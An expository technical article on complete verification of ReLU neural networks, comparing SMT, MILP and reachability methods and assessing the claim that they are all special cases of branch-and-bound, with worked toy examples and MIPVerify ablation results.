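# Neural network verifiers as branch-and-bound: how far SMT, MILP and reachability methods fit one scheme

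## The verification problem and the tools used to solve it

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a given set, or else finding an input on which it does not. Testing can find failures but cannot prove their absence, because the set of inputs is usually infinite and a network that answers correctly on a large sample may still fail on an input outside it. The field's standard test case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small networks take the course and speed of two aircraft as input and advise one of them whether to turn. A regulator would want to know that they never advise a turn into the other aircraft.

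Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that dedicated tools before 2017 could handle a single hidden layer of perhaps 10 to 20 nodes. Their own verifier could handle the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 nodes each. The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the queries on it vary only a single pixel. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked thirteen tools and report that the best combine fast bound computations on graphics processors with branch-and-bound, a search that repeatedly splits a problem and bounds the parts.

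That convergence is recent. The early exact methods drew on satisfiability modulo theories from logic, mixed-integer programming from operations research, and the analysis of reachable sets, and they looked quite different from one another. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that existing methods were special cases of branch-and-bound. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of the verification problem and of the general-purpose solvers inside the verifiers.

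### Networks, queries and counterexamples

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. A hidden layer then applies an activation function to every entry. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Writing z for the value that enters a ReLU and x for the value that leaves it, a layer computes

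z = W · (previous x) + bias, and then x = max(z, 0).

The last layer has no ReLU.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property of the output. The verifier determines whether any allowed input violates the property. Such an input is called a counterexample. The allowed set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate. For example, to check whether an image classifier is robust around one photograph, the box contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most some small ε, and the property is that the correct label scores higher than every other label.

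A verifier writes down the conditions that a counterexample to the property would have to meet, then looks for a solution. It returns SAT (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does, so UNSAT means that the property holds.

Bunel and colleagues put every query into one standard form. If the property is a linear inequality on the outputs, they append a layer that computes the left side minus the right side. Properties joined by "and" become a minimum of such differences, and those joined by "or" become a maximum. A few ReLUs can express both, because max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q. The resulting network has a single output, and the property holds exactly when the minimum of that output over all allowed inputs is positive. Any proven lower bound above zero settles the query as UNSAT, and any allowed input with an output of zero or less settles it as SAT, so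 a verifier does not need the exact minimum.

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) distinguish soundness from completeness. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. An incomplete verifier can be sound and very fast, but it leaves some true properties unproved. Results from VNN-COMP 2026 give a rough idea of how many. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample by gradient search and then tries to bound the output without splitting anything. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses splitting, proved 1,982. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because it ran without a graphics processor and the proposers of several benchmarks had removed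 the queries that simple bounding settles. The methods discussed below are all complete, at least in theory.

The definitions above concern real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. A counterexample close to the boundary of the property may therefore violate it in one program and not in another. The 2026 competition dealt with this by running each submitted input through one fixed reference program. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use that result to mark another tool's UNSAT answer as wrong.

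### Phases and linear programs

A ReLU has two phases: active, when z is at least zero and x = z, and inactive, when z is at most zero and x = 0. In each phase the ReLU is a linear function, and the condition for being in that phase is a linear inequality. Choosing a phase for every ReLU in the network therefore removes the maximum from the query. This leaves only linear equations and inequalities that encode the weights of each layer, the limits on the inputs, the chosen phases and the violated property. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses this reduction in the verifier Planet, and every complete method for ReLU networks depends on it somewhere.

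Finding a solution to such a list is linear programming, or LP. An LP solver takes linear inequalities over real-valued variables and, usually, a linear quantity to minimise. It returns a point where the minimum occurs, or it reports that no point meets all the inequalities. Algorithms with a polynomial running time exist, but Ehlers notes that the older simplex algorithm is often faster in practice, although its worst case is exponential. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents simplex as a simultaneous search for a solution and for a proof that there is none. One of its examples shows what such a proof looks like. Take the inequalities

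x + y ≥ 0, −x − 2y ≥ 2, −x + y ≥ 1.

Adding three times the first inequality, twice the second and once the third cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≥ 5. Every infeasible LP has a certificate of this kind, and inequalities with weight zero in it play no part in the contradiction. If some variables must also be whole numbers, the LP becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is much harder to solve in general.

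The running example of Bunel and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

a = ReLU(x1 + x2), b = ReLU(−x1 − x2), y = −a − b.

The property is y > −5. The sum s = x1 + x2 ranges from −4 to 4. If s ≥ 0, then a = s and b = 0; if s < 0, then a = 0 and b = −s. In both cases a + b = |s|, so y = −|s|. The minimum of y is −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The property holds with a margin of 1, and the answer is UNSAT.

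A verifier that tried every combination of phases would reach the same answer through four linear programs:

| Phase of a | Phase of b | Values of s left | Output y | Minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 4 | −s | −4 |
| inactive | active | −4 to 0 | s | −4 |
| active | active | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

Half of these cases are nearly empty because the two ReLUs receive the same sum with opposite signs. Such dependencies are common in real networks, and a verifier that detects them early has fewer cases to check.

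A verifier often does not need to try both phases of a ReLU. Suppose it knows a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the ReLU's input z. If l is zero or more, the ReLU is always active; if u is zero or less, it is always inactive. If l is negative and u is positive, the phase is still open and the ReLU is called unstable. Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, since their inputs, s and −s, each range from −4 to 4. If the network's inputs ran only from 0 to 2, neither ReLU would be unstable, and a single LP would settle the query. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs to make the same property harder to verify.

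### How many cases, and how hard

A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of phases, each of which gives a problem that is easy to solve on its own. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 10^90 combinations.

No one expects a method that avoids this kind of growth on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. It belongs to a class of search problems that are equally hard in the worst case and have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) agreed with the conclusion but found gaps in the argument. To show that a counterexample is easy to check, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it, but they did not show that a counterexample with a short description must exist. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phases and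 solve the LP that remains. Their repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the phases, not the continuous inputs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are.

Other restrictions on the network help little. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result to every input set that contains an open region, even when the property is only a threshold on the output. Strictly, NP-completeness applies to deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving that there is none is the complementary problem, which is coNP-hard. The link with logic is so direct that one competition benchmark consists of logical formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, rewritten as ReLU networks.

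2^n is only an upper bound, because many combinations of phases occur for no input. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) cite a bound on the number of linear regions, the pieces of input space on which the network is a single linear function. With d inputs and at most w ReLUs in each of k hidden layers, this number grows no faster than w^(kd). ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, which gives about 10^51 regions, ignoring the constant factor. That is far below 10^90 but still too many to enumerate. Froese and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of satisfiability, enumerating the regions is essentially the best an algorithm can do in the worst case.

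Practical verifiers can take advantage of the fact that trained networks are not worst cases. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the number of phase combinations that occur is typically far below the theoretical maximum, both before and throughout training. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that even after independent noise is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. This rules out the simplest version of a theorem that hard networks depend on delicate coincidences among their weights, which a little random noise would destroy. The networks people actually train may still be easier, but the result does not explain why they would be.

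### Relaxations

Verifiers can avoid enumerating cases by bounding many at once. They do this with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce. The minimum of the relaxation is therefore never above the true minimum, which makes it a safe lower bound. This bound may be enough to prove the property. If it isn't, the result is inconclusive, because the point that attains the relaxed minimum may be one that the network can never produce.

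Relaxations of ReLU networks differ mostly in which outputs they allow for a single unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u. Three of these relaxations are common.

Interval bounds keep only the range of each value, so they lose the connection between z and the output x. Since z is at most u, x lies between 0 and u. In the toy network, a and b each lie between 0 and 4, so the lowest y these ranges permit is −4 − 4 = −8.

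The relaxation that Bunel and colleagues attribute to Reluplex, called loose here, restores part of the connection:

x ≥ z, x ≥ 0, x ≤ u.

The loose relaxation is generally more informative than intervals. For example, it proves that a − s is never negative, while intervals give a lower bound of only −4. But it does not help prove the property in question, because at s = 0 the constraints still allow a = 4 and b = 4 together, so the bound on y is again −8.

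Ehlers replaced the flat ceiling x ≤ u with a sloping one:

x ≥ z, x ≥ 0, x ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

Drawn in the plane, with z across and x upwards, the permitted points form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), hence the name triangle relaxation. In the toy network l = −4 and u = 4 for both ReLUs, so the new constraints are

a ≤ (s + 4) / 2 and b ≤ (4 − s) / 2.

Adding them cancels s and leaves a + b ≤ 4. So y is at least −4, which is the true minimum, and the property follows without any splitting.

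| Relaxation | Area permitted for (s, a) | Lower bound on y | Proves y > −5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 32 | −8 | no |
| Loose | 24 | −8 | no |
| Triangle | 8 | −4 | yes |

For the last row, Bunel and colleagues instead give −3 and 5 as the refined lower and upper bounds on y, but their own equations yield −4 and 0. A lower bound of −3 cannot be right, since the network outputs −4 at (2, 2). The error doesn't affect their argument, because −4 is also above the threshold of −5.

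The triangle relaxation is not always this tight. For the same two ReLUs, a − b − s equals zero for every input, but the relaxation allows s = 0, a = 0 and b = 2, so it proves only that a − b − s is at least −2. The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where its upper bound is −ul/(u − l) above the true output. This gap is 2 when l = −4 and u = 4, falls to 0.8 when l is raised to −1, and disappears when the phase is fixed. Tighter bounds on z therefore give tighter triangles, and much of a verifier's computation goes into finding those bounds.

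*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the tightest convex relaxation considering only z and a is the convex hull of the function's graph, which for an unstable ReLU is the triangle. A relaxation can be tighter if it also considers the individual values that feed into z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives the tightest relaxation of this kind for one neuron. In the toy network, it includes the inequalities a ≤ x1 + 2 and a ≤ x2 + 2, whose average is the triangle's upper bound. At x1 = 2, x2 = −2, the triangle allows a to be as large as 2, while the second inequality forces it to its true value, 0.

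### SAT and SMT solvers

Relaxations and LPs handle the continuous part of a query. The choice of phases is binary, and computer scientists have a separate family of tools for binary choices.

A SAT solver decides whether a formula over true-or-false variables can be made true. The formula is normally a list of clauses, each of which must have at least one true member. The solver builds an assignment step by step. Take the clauses "p or q", "not p or r" and "not p or not r". If the solver tries p = true, the second clause forces r to be true and the third forces it to be false. Because of this contradiction, the solver goes back and sets p to false, and the first clause then forces q to be true. Deriving forced values in this way is called unit propagation, and it often fixes many variables after a single guess. Modern solvers also add new clauses derived from the contradictions they find.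 They routinely handle formulas far too large to solve by trying every assignment, although SAT is NP-complete.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver extends this to formulas whose basic statements can be, for example, linear inequalities over real numbers instead of true-or-false variables. Barrett and Tinelli's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes the predominant design as a SAT solver joined to one or more theory solvers. The standard architecture is called DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory. The SAT solver treats each inequality as an opaque true-or-false variable and selects which ones should hold. The theory solver, which for linear arithmetic is typically a version of simplex, checks whether those inequalities can hold together. If they cannot, the SAT solver has to select a different combination.

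A ReLU is easy to express in this format. For the toy network, the constraints are "either s ≥ 0 and a = s, or s ≤ 0 and a = 0", the same for b, and y ≤ −5. The SAT solver picks a side of each "either", the theory solver finds the resulting inequalities infeasible, and after at most four attempts the answer is UNSAT. This direct encoding performs badly on larger networks. Katz and colleagues found that the 2^n growth occurs in practice as well as in theory, which limits the approach to very small networks. Ehlers likewise describes general SMT solvers working through many phase combinations before they reach an answer.

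## What the unifying claim says

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2018), presents existing verifiers as special cases of branch-and-bound, an optimisation method that dates from 1960. The first version of the work was released in November 2017 as a comparative study.

The 2018 paper fits two verifiers into the scheme in detail, Reluplex and Planet. The longer 2020 article adds ReluVal, Neurify and a related method that chooses its splits by measuring how sensitive the bounds are to changes in the input limits. The wording about Reluplex also became stronger, changing from "can be mapped to" branch-and-bound for satisfiability in 2018 to "is a special case" in 2020. The 2020 abstract by Bunel and colleagues applies the later phrase to "previous verification methods" without qualification.

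Another change affects what the scheme covers. The 2018 algorithm keeps a list of "domains", and the text around it describes splitting the input domain. The 2020 version keeps a list of "problems", and a split may divide the input set or fix the phase of one ReLU. Reluplex and Planet split only on phases, so the later wording suits them better.

Neither version covers every kind of complete verifier. Both start from the MILP encoding of a query and concern how much a purpose-built solver could gain over a general one. Neither includes a verifier that computes exact reachable sets among its special cases, so extending the claim to that family requires a separate argument.

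### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 of the article works on the standard form, where the sign of a single output's minimum settles the query. The algorithm stores a list of open subproblems, each with a lower bound on its minimum. The list initially contains only the whole query. The algorithm also stores a global upper bound, the lowest output that any tested input has produced so far, and a global lower bound. The upper bound starts at plus infinity and the lower bound at minus infinity. The algorithm then repeats the following steps.

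1. The function pick_out takes one subproblem off the list.
2. The function split divides it into smaller subproblems that together cover it.
3. For each part, compute_UB finds an output value that the network attains somewhere in the part, and compute_LB finds a value that the output cannot fall below.
4. If the part's upper bound is lower than the global one, it becomes the new global upper bound, and the algorithm prunes the list, removing every waiting subproblem that can no longer contain the minimum.
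5. If the part's lower bound is below the global upper bound, the part joins the list. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
6. The global lower bound becomes the smallest lower bound on the list.

The algorithm stops when the global lower and upper bounds differ by at most a small tolerance ε, and returns the upper bound.

Of the two bounds, the lower bound is much harder to compute. The verifier can get an upper bound by running the network on any allowed input in the subproblem, so a heuristic search is good enough. A lower bound has to hold for every allowed input in the subproblem, so verifiers use relaxations to compute it.

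The split function must leave no gaps, because a counterexample could lie in one. Bunel and colleagues also require that the parts do not overlap. Splitting by phase breaks that rule slightly, since an input with z = 0 belongs to both the active and the inactive side, but this is harmless because at worst the verifier examines the same input twice.

Since the sign of the minimum is enough, the article also gives a satisfiability version, in which the global upper bound starts at 0. The algorithm then discards any subproblem with a positive lower bound and stops with a counterexample as soon as it finds an input with a negative output. Instead of computing a lower bound, the verifier can add the condition "output ≤ 0" to the relaxation and check whether the resulting constraints are feasible. They are infeasible exactly when the minimum of the relaxation is positive. SMT-style tools therefore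 fit the scheme, even though they report only whether a set of constraints is feasible and never compute a minimum.

The printed pseudocode needs a few repairs before it can run this way. It splits the original problem before bounding it, so even a trivial query needs one split. With a tolerance above zero, it could stop while a subproblem with a slightly negative lower bound was still on the list, so the satisfiability version should run until the list is empty. It also mishandles a minimum of exactly zero. The standard form's constraints count an input with an output of zero as a counterexample, but the pseudocode's comparisons are strict, so it would ignore such an input and discard the subproblem that contains it.

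A reviewer of *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018) noticed the same ambiguity about zero. In the reviews on the paper's NIPS page, the reviewer asked whether it might explain why Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, had returned invalid counterexamples in about 12% of cases in one benchmark.

### The same search with different relaxations

The toy network shows how much one setting can matter. Its output is y = −a − b, where a = ReLU(s), b = ReLU(−s) and s = x1 + x2 lies between −4 and 4. The property is y > −5, so the standard form minimises y + 5, whose true minimum is 1. Suppose the verifier first bounds the whole query, then splits on the phase of a, then on that of b.

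The triangle relaxation again gives y a lower bound of −4, so y + 5 is at least 1. The verifier therefore returns UNSAT after a single node of the search tree.

The loose relaxation allows a and b to reach 4 together, and the search takes five nodes:

| Subproblem | Lower bound on y + 5 | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query | −3 | splits on a |
| a inactive | 1 | discards it |
| a active | −3 | splits on b |
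| a active, b inactive | 1 | discards it |
| a active, b active | 5 | discards it |

The third row looks wasteful because if a is active, then s is at least 0, so b must be 0. The relaxation still allows b to be positive because it uses the upper limit of 4 that the verifier computed for b at the start. If the verifier recomputes its limits after each split, −s lies between −4 and 0, so b is inactive. The bound then rises to 1 and the search ends after three nodes.

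Recomputing the limits is therefore part of the bounding method, even though the formula for the relaxation stays the same. Bunel and colleagues built the verifier reluBaB to exploit this. It splits on phases, as Planet does, but updates all the limits inside the network at every step. They warn that the extra computation can outweigh the savings, and that updating only some layers is sometimes enough.

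This search cannot finish with plain interval bounds. Even after both phases are fixed as active, interval arithmetic lets a and b each reach 4 because it does not track that both depend on s. The bound is still −3, and no ReLU is left to split. If the verifier instead halves the input box, first along x1 and then along x2, the bound rises to −1 on the halves and 1 on the quarters, and the search ends after seven nodes. Whether a bounding method is complete can therefore depend on the branching rule, unless the verifier solves an exact LP once every phase is fixed.

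The order in which the verifier takes the subproblems makes no difference in any of these runs. The same is true of every UNSAT query in the satisfiability version, as long as the bounds and splits depend only on the subproblem itself, because the threshold stays at 0 and any subproblem without a positive bound must eventually be split. Order can still affect how soon the verifier finds a counterexample, if one exists, and a bad order can fill the memory. Order remains a research topic, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, by Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, builds a method around it.

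### The argument and its weakest step

The argument for unification has three premises. Every query can be written as a minimisation problem in which the sign of the minimum gives the answer. Every complete verifier, unless it settles the query immediately, splits the query into parts that together cover all the allowed inputs. Every verifier discards a part when a relaxation shows that it contains no counterexample. If all three hold, verifiers can differ only in how they bound a subproblem, how they split it and which subproblem they take next.

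The first premise holds for ReLU networks and for properties built from linear inequalities with "and" and "or". One of the NIPS reviewers remarked that the original problems have no objective to minimise, since the only question is whether a solution exists. The argument still holds, because answering that question does not require the value of the minimum. The reviewer's complaint was that the formulation leaves out tasks that use a trained network inside a larger optimisation problem, such as planning.

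The premise about splitting is also plausible for these networks, since a verifier that splits on phases can always keep splitting until only LPs remain. It is less obvious whether a verifier that propagates exact sets through the layers also "splits" in the required sense.

The premise about pruning is weaker, because Planet and Reluplex also prune in a way that Algorithm 1 does not. Bunel and colleagues note that both use conflict analysis, which finds combinations of splits that cannot lead to a solution and so allows further pruning. The 2020 article repeats this almost word for word. Algorithm 1 prunes only by comparing a lower bound with the global upper bound.

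In the 2020 article, the four best-known verifiers outside the MILP family fill the three settings as follows:

| Verifier | Bounding method | Branching rule | Search order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | symbolic intervals, which keep bounds as linear functions of the input | split one input coordinate, chosen by gradient | none specified |
| Neurify | LP solver | split on a phase, chosen by gradient | none specified |
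| Reluplex | loose relaxation | split on a phase, favouring ReLUs that often needed repair | left to the SMT core |
| Planet | triangle relaxation | split on a phase, no heuristic | none specified |

The last column is nearly empty, so the comparison of these verifiers in effect concerns two settings, bounding and branching. The improvements that Bunel and colleagues propose are also to these two. The Reluplex row is the most debatable. Reluplex keeps changing a full assignment of values until the constraints hold, and a reviewer thought this looked more like local search than branch-and-bound.

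### Three readings of "special case"

The phrase "special cases of branch-and-bound" can mean several things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

On the weak reading, the claim is that every correct UNSAT answer from a verifier has a proof in the form of a branch-and-bound tree. This is always true for ReLU networks, because splitting on every unstable ReLU gives a tree with up to 2^n leaves, each an infeasible LP with a certificate of the kind described earlier. The tree exists however the verifier found its answer, so the weak reading gives almost no information about the verifier. It becomes interesting only with a limit on tree size, because converting a short proof to this form might produce an enormous tree.

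The middle reading is that Algorithm 1, when run with the right bounding method, branching rule and search order, would visit essentially the same subproblems as the original verifier and discard them for the same reasons. This is the most natural meaning of "special case", and the table above implies it. One verifier with an extra source of pruning is enough to refute it.

The strong reading is that the three settings account for most of the difference in running time between verifiers. This is an empirical claim, and it doesn't follow from the middle reading, because two programs with identical settings can differ widely in speed if one uses a graphics processor or a faster LP solver. The strong reading could also be true even if the middle one were false, if a verifier had extra machinery that rarely affected its running time.

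Bunel and colleagues argue for something like the middle reading, but the practical value of their framework depends on the strong one. They look for weaknesses in how earlier verifiers bound and branch, fix them, and attribute the resulting speed-ups to those fixes. If most of the difference in speed came from something else, the framework would still describe verifiers correctly, but it would be a poor guide to building faster ones.

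### What the branches share

The middle reading needs a test that does not depend on how generously one describes a verifier, and Algorithm 1 provides one. It handles each subproblem using only the network, the subproblem and the global upper bound, which is the only information it has from other branches. In the satisfiability version, that bound stays at 0 until the search stops, so the branches share no information.

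In plain branch-and-bound, as the term is used here, results from one branch do not affect the work in another. If the property holds, two unconnected computers could therefore each take one half of the first split and build exactly the part of the tree that a single machine would have built. A verifier goes beyond this scheme when a result from one branch changes how it bounds, splits or discards a subproblem in another.

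A verifier that passes information from a subproblem to its own parts is still running plain branch-and-bound. For example, limits computed for the whole query are valid in every part of it, so the verifier can keep them, as it did in the five-node run above.

A conflict clause does count, because the verifier derives it from a dead end in one branch and it rules out a combination of phases everywhere in the search. So does a cut that the verifier infers in one branch and applies in others. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes a method of this kind, so verifiers called branch-and-bound can also fail the test, and the name now covers more than Algorithm 1.

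A verifier may keep a running score of which ReLUs have been useful to split on and use it in every branch. This changes the tree, so strictly it fails the test, although the score is not used to prove anything about a subproblem. A verifier may also start an LP from the solution of an earlier one, which saves time and normally does not change the tree. Grouping these techniques with conflict clauses would be misleading, because only the clauses and the cuts let a verifier discard a subproblem that the subproblem's own relaxation could not rule out.

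Changing only the search order can show whether a verifier shares information between branches. On an UNSAT query, plain branch-and-bound produces the same number of subproblems in any order, so if the number changes, information must be moving between branches.

The test has only a yes-or-no result. A verifier might share a great deal of information and gain almost nothing from it. The middle reading would then fail for that verifier, but the strong reading would be largely unaffected.

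### Could the claim be empty?

The scheme accepts any bounding method that returns a valid lower bound, so any complete verifier fits if the whole program is used as compute_LB on the original query. When the verifier proves that the minimum is positive, the algorithm discards the query, and the branch-and-bound tree has one node. If this is allowed, the claim that every verifier is a special case is trivially true.

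The pseudocode restricts what counts as a bounding method, because it calls compute_LB with only two arguments, the network and the subproblem. If we take that literally, the same subproblem must always get the same bound, whatever happened elsewhere in the search. A verifier that consults a growing store of conflict clauses does not meet this condition.

Treating the clauses as part of the subproblem would not fit Algorithm 1, because a new clause would then have to change every subproblem waiting on the list. The algorithm's only step that affects waiting subproblems is pruning, which removes those whose lower bounds are too high.

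A memoryless bounding method could still contain an entire search, so a further restriction is needed. Bunel and colleagues say that lower bounds usually come from convex relaxations. Making this a requirement rules out a hidden search, because a convex relaxation never divides the subproblem into cases. It also means that some reasonable designs no longer fit the scheme neatly, which seems acceptable. For example, a verifier that calls a MILP solver to tighten the limits on a single ReLU is running one branch-and-bound search inside another. With both restrictions, the middle reading is a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

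The algorithm itself was not new. One NIPS reviewer called it very standard in discrete optimisation and its technical novelty "somewhat limited", but found it useful to see two existing methods described in common terms. Another liked the framework but wanted the experiments to cover a much wider range of branching methods, and suggested the open solver SCIP, which includes many of them. The third reviewer was the most enthusiastic and knew of no earlier unified framework for the problem.

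A better defence of the framework is that it suggests combinations nobody had tried. Wong and Kolter had published a fast way to compute lower bounds in order to train robust networks. Bunel and colleagues used it in the branching rule of their verifier, BaBSB. For each input coordinate, BaBSB estimates a lower bound for both halves of a split, then picks the coordinate for which the lower of the two estimates is highest. The estimates don't need to be tight, since they only rank the coordinates and an LP solver computes the proper bounds afterwards. The 2020 article adds a similar rule for choosing which ReLU to split, partly because trying every coordinate becomes slow when the input is an image.

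### A different way to sort the same verifiers

Liu and colleagues classify the methods differently in their survey, also published in 2020. They name three basic kinds of analysis. Reachability methods push the input set through the network layer by layer. Optimisation methods treat the network as a constraint and try to falsify the property. Search methods look for a case that violates the property, usually with help from one of the other two. Combining these gives five categories. The right-hand column below describes each category in the terms of Algorithm 1, which the survey does not do.

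| Category in the survey | Examples | In terms of branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | ExactReach, Ai2 | set propagation, with any splitting inside it |
| Primal optimisation | NSVerify, MIPVerify | one MILP, with the search inside the solver |
| Dual optimisation | Duality, ConvDual | a bounding method without splitting |
| Search and reachability | ReluVal, Neurify | splitting, with bounds from propagated sets |
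| Search and optimisation | Planet, Reluplex, BaB | splitting, with bounds from linear constraints |

Bunel and co-authors developed BaB, the method in the last row. The survey lists it as one of about twenty methods, but notes that its modular design "can serve as a unified framework" for others such as Reluplex and Planet. This claim is more modest than the one in the 2020 abstract, and it mentions only the two verifiers that the 2018 paper had worked through.

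The two classifications conflict less than they seem to, because in branch-and-bound terms reachability and optimisation are mostly two ways to bound a subproblem, while search covers the branching rule and the search order. The survey also notes overlaps between its own categories. ReluVal and BaB both divide the input box repeatedly, and ExactReach and Neurify both split sets according to the phases of hidden ReLUs, although the survey classifies ExactReach under reachability alone.

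Liu and colleagues classify verifiers by the techniques used in their design, which helps anyone who wants to implement one, while Bunel and co-authors classify them by what happens during a run. The difference is clearest for MIPVerify. Liu and colleagues list it under optimisation with no search, because its own code only writes a MILP and passes it to a solver, where any search takes place.

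## MILP verifiers: branch-and-bound inside a general solver

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents MIPVerify, which leaves the search to a general MILP solver, normally Gurobi. Such solvers use branch-and-bound themselves, so MILP verifiers should be the easiest family to fit into the unified scheme. The encoding and the solver's first bound fit it closely, but the later steps fit less well because modern solvers do much besides branching and bounding.

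### One binary variable for each unstable ReLU

Take an unstable ReLU with input z, output x and known limits l < 0 < u on z. The encoding adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes x ≤ 0, so x = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, which is the inactive phase. The fourth becomes x ≤ z − l and has no effect, because z is never below l.

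If δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes x ≤ z, so x = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, which is the active phase, and the third becomes x ≤ u, which already holds.

Each value of δ thus makes one upper limit exact and the other redundant. The constants that make a limit redundant, u and −l, must be large enough not to exclude any real behaviour of the network. Modellers traditionally write M for such a constant, hence the name big-M encoding. A ReLU whose phase is already fixed needs no binary variable.

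The solver starts by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the MILP into an LP. To see which pairs (z, x) this LP allows, multiply the third inequality by −l and the fourth by u, both of which are positive:

−l·x ≤ −l·u·δ

u·x ≤ u·z − u·l + u·l·δ

Adding them cancels δ and leaves (u − l)x ≤ u(z − l), or

x ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

This is the sloping side of the triangle relaxation. Conversely, for any point in the triangle, δ = x/u lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies all four inequalities. The relaxed encoding and the triangle therefore allow the same pairs, so a MILP solver given the same limits l and u starts from the same bound as Planet.

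Tjeng and colleagues note that the encoding is as tight as possible only when nothing is known about z beyond its limits. Inequalities that use the values feeding into z, such as a ≤ x2 + 2 in the toy network, can tighten it further.

Several earlier MILP verifiers used a single constant, M = max(−l, u), and wrote x ≤ Mδ and x ≤ z + M(1 − δ). With δ restricted to 0 and 1, this symmetric version is just as exact. Its relaxation is looser, because eliminating δ now gives

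x ≤ (z + M) / 2.

Suppose l = −1 and u = 4, so M = 4. At z = −1, the triangle allows only the true output, 0, but the symmetric version allows outputs up to 1.5. At z = 0, the triangle allows up to 0.8 and the symmetric version up to 2. The symmetric version can be even looser when the bounds are lopsided. With l = −1 and u = 0.1, the true output never exceeds 0.1, but at z = 0.1 the symmetric version allows up to 0.55. The two versions coincide only when −l = u, as in the toy network.

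### MIPVerify and the cost of good limits

The encoding needs l and u before the solver can start, and much of MIPVerify's design concerns how to compute them. Interval arithmetic takes very little compute, but its bounds become loose in deeper layers. A tighter method minimises and maximises z over the relaxation of all the earlier layers, which requires solving two LPs per ReLU. Solving the same two problems as MILPs gives exact bounds, but each may take exponential time.

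MIPVerify uses a fast method to bound each ReLU's input and moves to a slower one only if the ReLU's phase is still undecided, which Tjeng and colleagues call progressive tightening. For example, a ReLU with interval limits of 0.3 and 9 is certainly active, and finding that its true upper limit is 5 would not change how MIPVerify encodes it. The procedure can end with a full MILP, which the solver may stop early because the best bound it has proved so far is always valid. In the published experiments, however, Tjeng and colleagues stopped at LP.

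MIPVerify also computes the limits over only the inputs allowed by the query (the restricted input domain), rather than over every valid image. Finally, it uses the asymmetric encoding with separate l and u. Tjeng and colleagues removed these choices one at a time to estimate what each contributed. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained for robustness, and each query allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1.

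| Removed from MIPVerify | Computing limits (s) | Solving the MILP (s) | Total (s) | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Restricted input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Asymmetric limits | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

The times are means per image. The row for the restricted input domain excludes the 3,593 seconds the verifier spent once computing limits that it could reuse for every image.

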